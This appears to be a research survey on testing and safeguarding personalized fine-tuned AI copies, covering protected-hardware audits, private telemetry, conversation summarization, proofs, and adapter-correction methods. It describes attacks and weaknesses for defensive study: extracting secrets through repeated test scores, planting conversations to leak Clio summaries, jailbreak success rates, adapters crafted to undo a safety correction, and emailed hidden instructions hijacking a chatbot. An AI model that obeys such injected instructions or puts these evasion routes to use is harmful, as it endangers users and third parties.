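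Releasing only the score removes most of the risk. A number from 0 to 330 carries at most log₂(331) ≈ 8.4 bits. But a year of nightly scores could carry about 3,000 bits, and a dishonest tester could use them to extract secrets. For example, the tester could ask whether the owner has diabetes and count "yes" as a failure. The owner therefore needs to know which test the provider ran.

### Tests inside protected hardware

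A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the machine's operator. A procedure called attestation lets outsiders check what it is running. The chip computes checksums of the software it has loaded and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the checksums with those of published software.

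In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a protected machine to test Llama-3.1-8B. The machine first attests to its software and to a fresh encryption key. The model's provider and the auditor check this, then send the machine the encrypted weights and test. The machine runs the test and publishes one overall result, signed together with checksums of the model and the test. When the model later answers a user, the machine can attest that the weights are the ones that produced the published result.

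For a personal copy, the checksums would have to cover the base model, the adapter revision and the settings that combine them. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that an adapter can load correctly and still have no effect if the software scales its contribution to zero. A provider could make that mistake and test the base model instead of the copy. The system in that paper runs one private adapter inside protected Intel hardware. The adapter's owner checks the attestation before handing over the decryption key, and the client checks it before sending prompts. The system answers ordinary prompts and was not built for safety tests.

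Cost is no longer a serious obstacle. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. With the prototype, 330 answers of 64 tokens would take more than three hours and cost about $1.22. Protected GPUs are much faster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a throughput loss of only 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100.

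Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different manufacturers, which makes a false score less likely. But each extra machine is another place where the weights could leak.

Since 2024, Apple has offered consumers a service that runs on protected hardware. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, an iPhone encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after answering. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centers, with NVIDIA and Intel hardware. Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, uses AMD-based protection, according to The Hacker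 News (2025).

Apple's design can't be applied directly to personal copies. It requires the server to keep no user data after each request, and *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that this is probably impossible if the service trains on user data, because the weights retain some of it. Apple also hides which user sent a request, whereas loading someone's adapter reveals that all the requests for it come from the same customer. A provider could instead store each adapter encrypted and release the key only to machines running approved software.

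In the OpenAI talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such infrastructure can support strong safeguards without routine human access to users' data, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. An owner whose copy fails a test may want to see the answers that failed. The protected machine could encrypt them so that only she can read them.

### Noisy totals from users' devices

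If a copy runs on a phone, the phone can run the test and report whether the copy passed. Differential privacy limits what such reports reveal about any one person by adding random noise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and any set of possible results S,

P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S )

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε at 1, one user's data can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely.

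A system can count failing copies and add noise to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. Suppose a million phones report, and the provider investigates whenever the noisy total exceeds 3. With ε at 1, the provider would investigate 2.5 percent of the time if every copy is fine and 6.8 percent of the time if one is bad. It would nearly always miss the one bad copy, which is unavoidable because a total that revealed that copy would also reveal something about its owner. Ten bad copies would almost always trigger an investigation.

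Repeated tests need more noise because the privacy loss adds up. If 30 nightly reports must share a total ε of 1, each gets an ε of 1/30. The noise in each report then stays within about ±90 copies 95 percent of the time, so ten bad copies would go unnoticed and a hundred would barely stand out.

These figures apply only if a trusted system adds up the true results before adding the noise. Otherwise, each phone has to randomize its own report. With ε at 1, it would report the true result 73 percent of the time and the opposite 27 percent of the time. About 269,000 phones with good copies would report a failure. The provider can correct for this on average, but its estimate of the number of bad copies would still be uncertain by about 1,900 either way, enough to hide hundreds of bad ones.

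Google uses protected hardware as the trusted system. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Pixel phones upload encrypted transcripts from the Recorder app if their users have opted in. Each upload specifies which processing steps may decrypt it. A language model in protected hardware sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only totals, with ε at 1 for each user. A model in the same system can also grade the output of AI features on the phone. It could presumably grade a personal copy's answers to harmful requests too, but Google hasn't reported doing so.

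A total also can't show whose copy failed. The phone knows its own result, however, and can warn its owner without telling the provider.

### Summaries of real conversations

Fixed tests find only the failures their designers thought of. Real conversations can reveal others, and *Clio* (2024) introduced a way for Anthropic to study these conversations without having staff read them. A language model answers the same question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar answers and discards small groups. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final model checks the descriptions for private information.

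Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, seeing only the grouped results. The company found that badly worded questions could produce misleading groups, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where nothing went wrong.

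Grouping also hides rare failures. Suppose 100 of a million equally active copies are bad, and the provider samples 250,000 conversations. About 25 will come from bad copies. If the system discards groups of fewer than 50, those conversations can't form a group of their own even if they all contain the same dangerous advice. Anthropic has a separate, restricted-access version of Clio for safety work, and it can link that version's results to accounts to trace individual cases.

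The summaries can leak private facts too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations. They could recover the medical history in up to 65 percent of the invented medical chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It hired a team from Imperial College London to test the published summaries, and the team identified no users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the test didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations.

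*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Google's successor to Clio, replaces Clio's filters with differential privacy. It adds noise when grouping conversations and choosing the keywords that describe each group. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied the method to 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04. This protects privacy much more firmly than filters do, but they describe the guarantee as covering individual conversations, so it would be weaker for someone with many conversations in the sample. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50, so their method would miss rare failures too.

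### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A provider can also prove its test results mathematically. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After the test, it produces a proof that those weights gave the reported result. If the proof is zero-knowledge, whoever checks it learns nothing else.

Such proofs used to be very slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The system in *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for a model with 32 billion weights, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on a model with 13 billion. Faster hardware explains part of the difference, and Sable's proofs are not yet zero-knowledge. *Sable* also cites FlashProve, which does offer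 zero-knowledge proofs and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight in use.

At FlashProve's rate, proving 330 exchanges of 100 tokens each with an eight-billion-weight model would take

330 × 100 × (8 × 10⁹) × (0.56 × 10⁻¹²) = 148 seconds

on one GPU. Proving the test for a million copies would keep about 1,700 GPUs busy for a day. This is only a rough estimate, because FlashProve's figure comes from a much larger model of a different design and includes no adapter.

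The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* produces proofs that take 12 milliseconds to check, but the proofs contain some of the model's weights. For a personal copy, those weights could expose part of what the adapter learned from its owner.

Cryptographers have also worked on proofs of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) lets a provider prove that it carried out LoRA fine-tuning correctly without revealing the adapter or the training data. This would show that the provider followed an approved procedure, but a correctly trained copy can still be unsafe. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a provider reuse its commitment to published weights in later audits. The copies in a fleet could therefore share one commitment to the base model, but each new adapter revision would need its own.

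A proof about a test doesn't show that the provider uses the same weights to answer users. The provider would have to prove its ordinary answers too, which would take about 0.45 seconds per 100-token exchange at FlashProve's rate. Proving a random sample would take less time, but the provider must not be able to predict which answers the auditor will choose.

### A copy that only its owner holds

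When only the owner holds and runs a copy, any test depends on their consent. Even a valid proof covers only the file the owner chose to test, and they could use a different one afterwards.

Relying on consent also distorts the results. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are bad. If 60 percent of the owners of good copies agree to a test but only 10 percent of the owners of bad ones do, the provider will find 100 bad copies among the 599,500 it tests. It would estimate that about 167 of the million copies are bad, one sixth of the true number. Testing more volunteers wouldn't correct this if the owners of bad copies were still that much less likely to agree.

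The Open Anonymity Project, started by the doctoral students Ken Liu and Erik Chi, aims to keep AI companies from knowing who their users are. Its chat app, *oa-chat*, uses blind signatures. A server signs an access ticket without seeing its contents, so it can later verify the ticket but can't link it to the person who received it. Each session uses a new key. The company that runs the model sees the prompts but can't tell whether a hundred requests came from one person or a hundred people.

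In Brave's podcast interview *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu argues that many questions, such as where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, are sensitive only because the company knows who asked them. Liu also expects the law to lag behind data collection, and doubts that companies have enough incentive to protect users on their own. But anonymity doesn't protect someone who uploads a CV before a therapy session, because the text identifies them.

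An adapter on a provider's server would undermine this anonymity, because every request for it would come from the same person. Liu instead proposes a "secretary", an open model that knows the user well and runs on the user's device or in protected hardware. It would handle most personal questions itself and pass harder ones to a stronger model, revealing as little as possible. If the secretary's weights were trained on the user's data, it would be a personal copy. The company behind the stronger model could still refuse a dangerous request, but it couldn't connect that request to earlier ones or warn the user that the secretary was misbehaving.

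An AI secretary running in protected hardware could be given an attested test. One running on a phone could be tested only with its owner's cooperation, unless the owner lets other people use it. A client who can talk to it can also send it the standard harmful requests and read the answers.

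## What should personalization be allowed to change, and how can the limit be enforced?

Users should be free to change the tone, opinions and habits of a personal copy of a model, but limits that protect other people should be the same in every copy. Published proposals differ on who should set those limits. No method yet guarantees that a copy will stay within them after fine-tuning, though some methods have greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning in laboratory models.

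### Three positions on one request

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a useful test case in which a user wants a personal model to write large numbers of misogynistic comments for social media. The comments would satisfy the user but harm the women who read them.

Their policy framework has three tiers. Tier one covers answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child abuse material and threats of violence or sexual assault. The law determines what belongs there, and the company that supplies the model must block it. Tier two contains optional rules added by the supplier or by a company that builds an app on the model. These rules can require content as well as prohibit it, for example by requiring several viewpoints on a contested question. In tier three, users set their own preferences. No tier can override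 an earlier one, so users can't personalize a model to explain bomb-making if its supplier has ruled that out.

Under this framework, the answer to the misogynistic request depends on the country and the company. Comments that threaten rape fall under tier one, as do other hateful comments where the law bans them. Where those other comments are legal, the user can get them unless the company forbids them. Kirk and colleagues clearly regard racist and extremist models as harmful, but leave open which principles companies should use to fill tier two. They also suggest that a model could respond to some tier-two requests with a warning instead of a refusal, but this wouldn't help the women if the model then wrote the comments.

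In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025, revised 2026) worries more about what other AI systems will do to the user. Gwern's great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle phone calls because of scams, so she had her daughter screen them. Gwern expects many more people to need such protection as AI-written fraud and propaganda improve, and doubts that chatbot companies will provide it, because they profit from advertising, subscriptions and replacing workers. Gwern instead proposes an AI copy of the user, trained on everything available about them, that shares their values, works on their behalf and screens their messages.

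Gwern argues that a general chatbot will serve whoever writes the prompt, so hidden instructions in an email can turn it against its user. Gwern speculates that a personal copy that can recognize its owner would be no more likely to obey the email than the owner would. The essay also argues that a copy becomes less trustworthy whenever its developer makes it more polite or cautious than its owner. In Gwern's view, the copy should be able to be rude, profane or heretical, and the owner's ethics are not the developer's responsibility.

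Under these principles, a committed misogynist's copy should write the comments, because its owner would. The women's copies could filter them out, but few of the women would have one, because Gwern recommends designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month at first. The comments could also influence other readers. Gwern accepts that company rules may have a place in widely deployed superintelligent systems, but none of the essay's three core principles protects anyone except the owner. Gwern would also use a base model instead of a standard chatbot, because base models are more diverse, so the copy might start with little safety training.

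Providers' published rules are closer to the three tiers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, let users change many things but keep some rules fixed for everyone. OpenAI's fixed rules cover hateful content about protected groups, so its models should refuse to write the comments. Anthropic's short list of absolute limits covers dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material. It doesn't cover the comments, so Claude should use its judgment and weigh the harm to others.

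The test case supports fixed limits on harm to people who never chose the copy. Gwern's argument is stronger for matters that mainly concern the owner, because a company that adjusts someone's opinions through their own assistant has a worrying amount of power over them. Harm to the owner is a harder case. The simulated users who approved when a model encouraged their drug use were getting what they wanted, but a copy guided only by their approval would keep encouraging it.

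Kirk and colleagues expected limits to be hard to enforce because personalized models keep changing and differ between users. They therefore wanted the tier-one limits to apply to all users and remain in place after every training update. But a written rule doesn't stop training from weakening a model's refusals, so a provider also needs technical safeguards.

### Correcting an adapter after training

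One option is to let personal training run as usual and then correct the adapter. The method by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, starts with the change that the developer's own training made to each of the base model's matrices:

V = W − W_pre

Here W is the base model's matrix, and W_pre is the same matrix before the developer trained the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The method finds the main input and output directions of V, enough to account for 95 percent of its squared size. It then splits the adapter's change, ΔW = BA, into four parts:

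ΔW = P_L ΔW P_R + P_L ΔW (I − P_R) + (I − P_L) ΔW P_R + (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R)

P_R keeps only the part of a signal that lies along V's main input directions, P_L does the same for output directions, and I leaves a signal unchanged. The first part of ΔW therefore uses only directions that the developer's training also used, and the method keeps it whole. It multiplies each of the other three parts by

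γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the squared size of that part, and E_ref is the squared size of the first part plus 5 percent of the total. Suppose the first part accounts for 20 percent of the total and the others for 40, 30 and 10 percent. The method then shrinks those three to 38, 45 and 71 percent of their original size. Finally, it compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank, so the file doesn't grow.

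The researchers trained adapters for two small models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model didn't refuse and its average score for following detailed instructions.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: not refused | Llama-3.2-3B: instructions | Gemma-3-4B: not refused | Gemma-3-4B: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
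| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA, which projects selected matrices fully | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| RESTA, which adds a safety change to the weights | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA made both Llama and Gemma slightly safer than they were without an adapter. It kept 60 percent of the adapter's improvement on Llama and slightly increased the improvement on Gemma. SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but not on Llama, so a provider can't assume that a method that works on one base model will work on another.

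These adapters were trained on deliberately unsafe examples rather than one person's records. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues chose this setup because harmless data damaged safety inconsistently in their preliminary tests. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and didn't check whether the corrected models also refused harmless requests. The instruction test also doesn't show how much of a user's style would survive the correction, and personal habits may be stored mostly in the parts that the method shrinks.

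Another weakness is that projection ignores the sign of a change. An adapter that reversed the main changes in V would undo much of the safety training, yet it would lie entirely in the part that CSULoRA keeps. Ordinary personal data are unlikely to produce such an adapter, but someone who knew about the correction could build one. The CSULoRA paper calls the directions only a proxy for safety, since V includes other things the model learned at that stage, and it cites doubts about whether safety has separate directions at all.

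The correction should require little computation per user. The provider can calculate the directions once for each base model. Correcting a new revision then requires some matrix calculations but no training. The study doesn't report how long the correction takes.

### A shared safety adapter or safety examples

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, put additional safety training into a separate adapter. They trained it on 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. For comparison, they trained all of the model's weights on the same examples, once alone and once with 12,000 general examples added. The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow. Attack success is the percentage of jailbreaks that worked.

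| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, SaladBench | Conversation, out of 10 | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 24.62% | 7.43 | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| All weights, safety examples only | 0.05% | 0.02% | 6.06 | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| All weights, safety and general examples | 15.30% | 3.22% | 7.10 | 42.0% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, safety examples only | 0.45% | 0.24% | 7.31 | 45.6% | 53.5% |

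The safety adapter stopped almost all the attacks with little loss of ability. The loss was larger on Mistral-7B, where the general knowledge score fell from 56.8 to 53.4 percent. Models with all their weights trained on safety examples alone often refused harmless requests too.

Mou and colleagues explain the small loss by comparing the safety adapter's strongest input directions with those of the original weights. The largest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training, where 0 means two directions are perpendicular and 1 means they are the same. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, so a low value doesn't show that safety has a region of its own. Their comparison with adapters for finance and programming is better evidence, because those adapters overlapped more with the original directions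 and did more damage to general ability.

A provider could use one safety adapter alongside every personal adapter:

h = Wx + B_s A_s x + B_u A_u x

Here s is the shared safety adapter and u is the user's own adapter. The provider would train the safety adapter once and could merge it into W to avoid extra storage per user. But Mou and colleagues tested it only on shared models. A personal adapter changes the signals that reach the safety adapter in later layers and could weaken its effect. The closest evidence comes from Han's safety patches, which recovered only part of what small Qwen models had lost in fine-tuning.

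The provider could also update the safety adapter when it discovers new attacks. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, three rounds of updates reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 18.3 percent to 10.8, 5.8 and then 1.5 percent. But each update would change the model underneath every personal adapter, so the provider would have to check that those adapters still worked.

Mixing safety examples into each user's training data avoids this problem but adds work to every training run. The 2023 study of fine-tuning showed that it is also only a partial remedy. The right mixture is hard to find. When Mou and colleagues added general examples, the model regained most of the ability it had lost in full training on safety examples, but many WildJailbreak attacks worked again.

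For a user with few records, the safety examples would take up most of the training time. In the phone study by Chen and colleagues, retraining a model with four billion weights on 83 films took about 10 minutes. Adding 250 safety examples of similar length would raise that to about 40 minutes.

### Leaving each user less to change

LINEUP, a system by Sui and colleagues, trains only eight numbers on a user's records, compared with 4.19 million in the separate adapters they tested. They also prove a limit on how far a fixed number of training steps can move the eight numbers from their starting values.

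A provider could therefore test safety by restricting each number to a fixed range and trying all 256 combinations of the highest and lowest values. With the 330 standard harmful requests, this would take 84,480 answers. LINEUP also combines four of its 32 shared adapters for each question, which allows 35,960 sets. Testing every set on each request would take about 11.9 million answers, compared with 330 million for a million separate adapters. The provider would have to repeat these tests only when it changed the shared parts.

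The tests could still miss failures, because the proportions of the four adapters vary continuously and a model can fail between the values tested. Nobody has measured the effect on refusals either. Eight numbers may also be too few for the kind of copy that Gwern wants. At 16 bits each they hold 128 bits, and Gwern estimates that describing someone's personality and moral values may take thousands. LINEUP can use more information from the user's history when it selects shared adapters, but it can only choose from those the provider has put in the bank.

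### Filters and rollback

A shared output filter is a classifier, separate from the personal copies, that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that break fixed rules. Personal training can't weaken the filter, and the provider has to test only one filter for all its users. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 2 already blocked some unsafe requests.

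There appear to be no published tests of such filters on personal copies, but an example shows the likely trade-off. Suppose a copy answers 45 percent of harmful requests, as one of Guo and colleagues' models did. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful answers would reduce this to 4.5 percent. If it also blocks 0.1 percent of harmless answers, and a million users each receive ten of these a day, it would wrongly block 10,000 a day. The filter needs no storage per user, but the provider must pay to run it on every answer.

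A filter would stop the misogynistic comments only if the provider's rules forbid them and the classifier recognizes each one as hateful. It would probably miss much sycophancy, because an answer that wrongly agrees with the user can look harmless. It also protects people only from copies the provider runs, since someone with a copy on their own computer could remove the filter.

Providers can also screen training data for harmful material, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

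If a bad update gets through anyway, the provider can restore an earlier revision. The copy is then only as safe as it was at that point, and the user loses whatever it has learned since. The next training run could also bring the fault back, so the provider should leave the suspect records out of training until it has found the cause. Keeping revisions from the previous day, week and month would take 105 MB per user for the phone adapters described earlier. These revisions would not help if the fault was in the base model.

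### Moving personal copies to a repaired base model

To fix a flaw in the base model, a provider may have to replace the model that every adapter runs on. Chen and colleagues report that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. An old adapter may work badly on the new model or not load at all. For example, compared with Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers instead of 28, a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers, and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens instead of 151,936.

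If the user's records still exist, the provider can train a new adapter on them. Gwern's design keeps a permanent log partly for this reason. Heirloom, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, is for phones that have discarded the user's choices but still have the old personal copy. In the film-tagging task, the phone keeps up to 128 film descriptions without the user's tags. The old copy reads each description and records a probability for each of the 15 tags. The phone then removes the old model from memory, loads the new one, and trains a new adapter to minimize

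Σ p_old(tag) log [ p_old(tag) / p_new(tag) ]

averaged over the films. This measures how far the new copy's predictions differ from the old copy's. Training starts from the vendor's general adapter for the new model. The recorded probabilities take up only about 3.8 KB, and the phone never needs both models in memory at once. For tasks such as writing headlines, the old copy writes an answer and the new one learns to reproduce it.

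The table shows how many film tags each version got right for 19 users from the public LaMP data.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal copy | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with the vendor's general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Heirloom with public film descriptions | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| Heirloom with the user's stored descriptions | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
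| New adapter trained on the user's own tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Heirloom preserved nearly all of the benefit of personalization. With the old base model and only its general adapter as the teacher, accuracy was about 44 percent or lower in all three upgrades, so the improvement came from the user's old adapter. But keeping too few descriptions can reduce accuracy. In product rating, where each user had 450 training reviews, accuracy was 72.9 percent with 128 stored reviews and 74.5 percent with all of them.

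On a phone, moving a copy to the new four-billion-weight Qwen model took 38 minutes and 20 percent of the battery. Retraining on the user's tags took about 10 minutes and 5 percent of the battery. With public descriptions, Heirloom took about two hours and an estimated 60 percent of the battery, which is still feasible overnight.

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, changed answers, time and energy, but not refusals. They found that Heirloom tends to preserve the old copy's wrong answers along with its right ones, which could defeat the purpose of an upgrade meant to fix a flaw. Film tags are unlikely to transfer dangerous behavior, but in open conversation the new adapter would learn from text that the flawed model wrote. If the stored questions included harmful requests that the old copy answered, the new copy could learn to answer them too. A provider could leave such questions out,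 or train the new copy to give the repaired model's answers to them. Neither precaution has been tested with Heirloom.

The upgrade doesn't have to wait for training to finish. Recording the old four-billion-weight model's predictions took only about 1.5 minutes, after which the phone could delete the model. The user could then use the new model with the vendor's general adapter until the personal one was ready, though film tagging would be 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate during that time.

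Before switching to the new personal copy, the provider should send the 330 harmful requests to the new base model, the same model with the vendor's adapter, and the personal copy. If the personal copy answers requests that the other two refuse, the provider should keep the user on the vendor's adapter while it looks for the cause.
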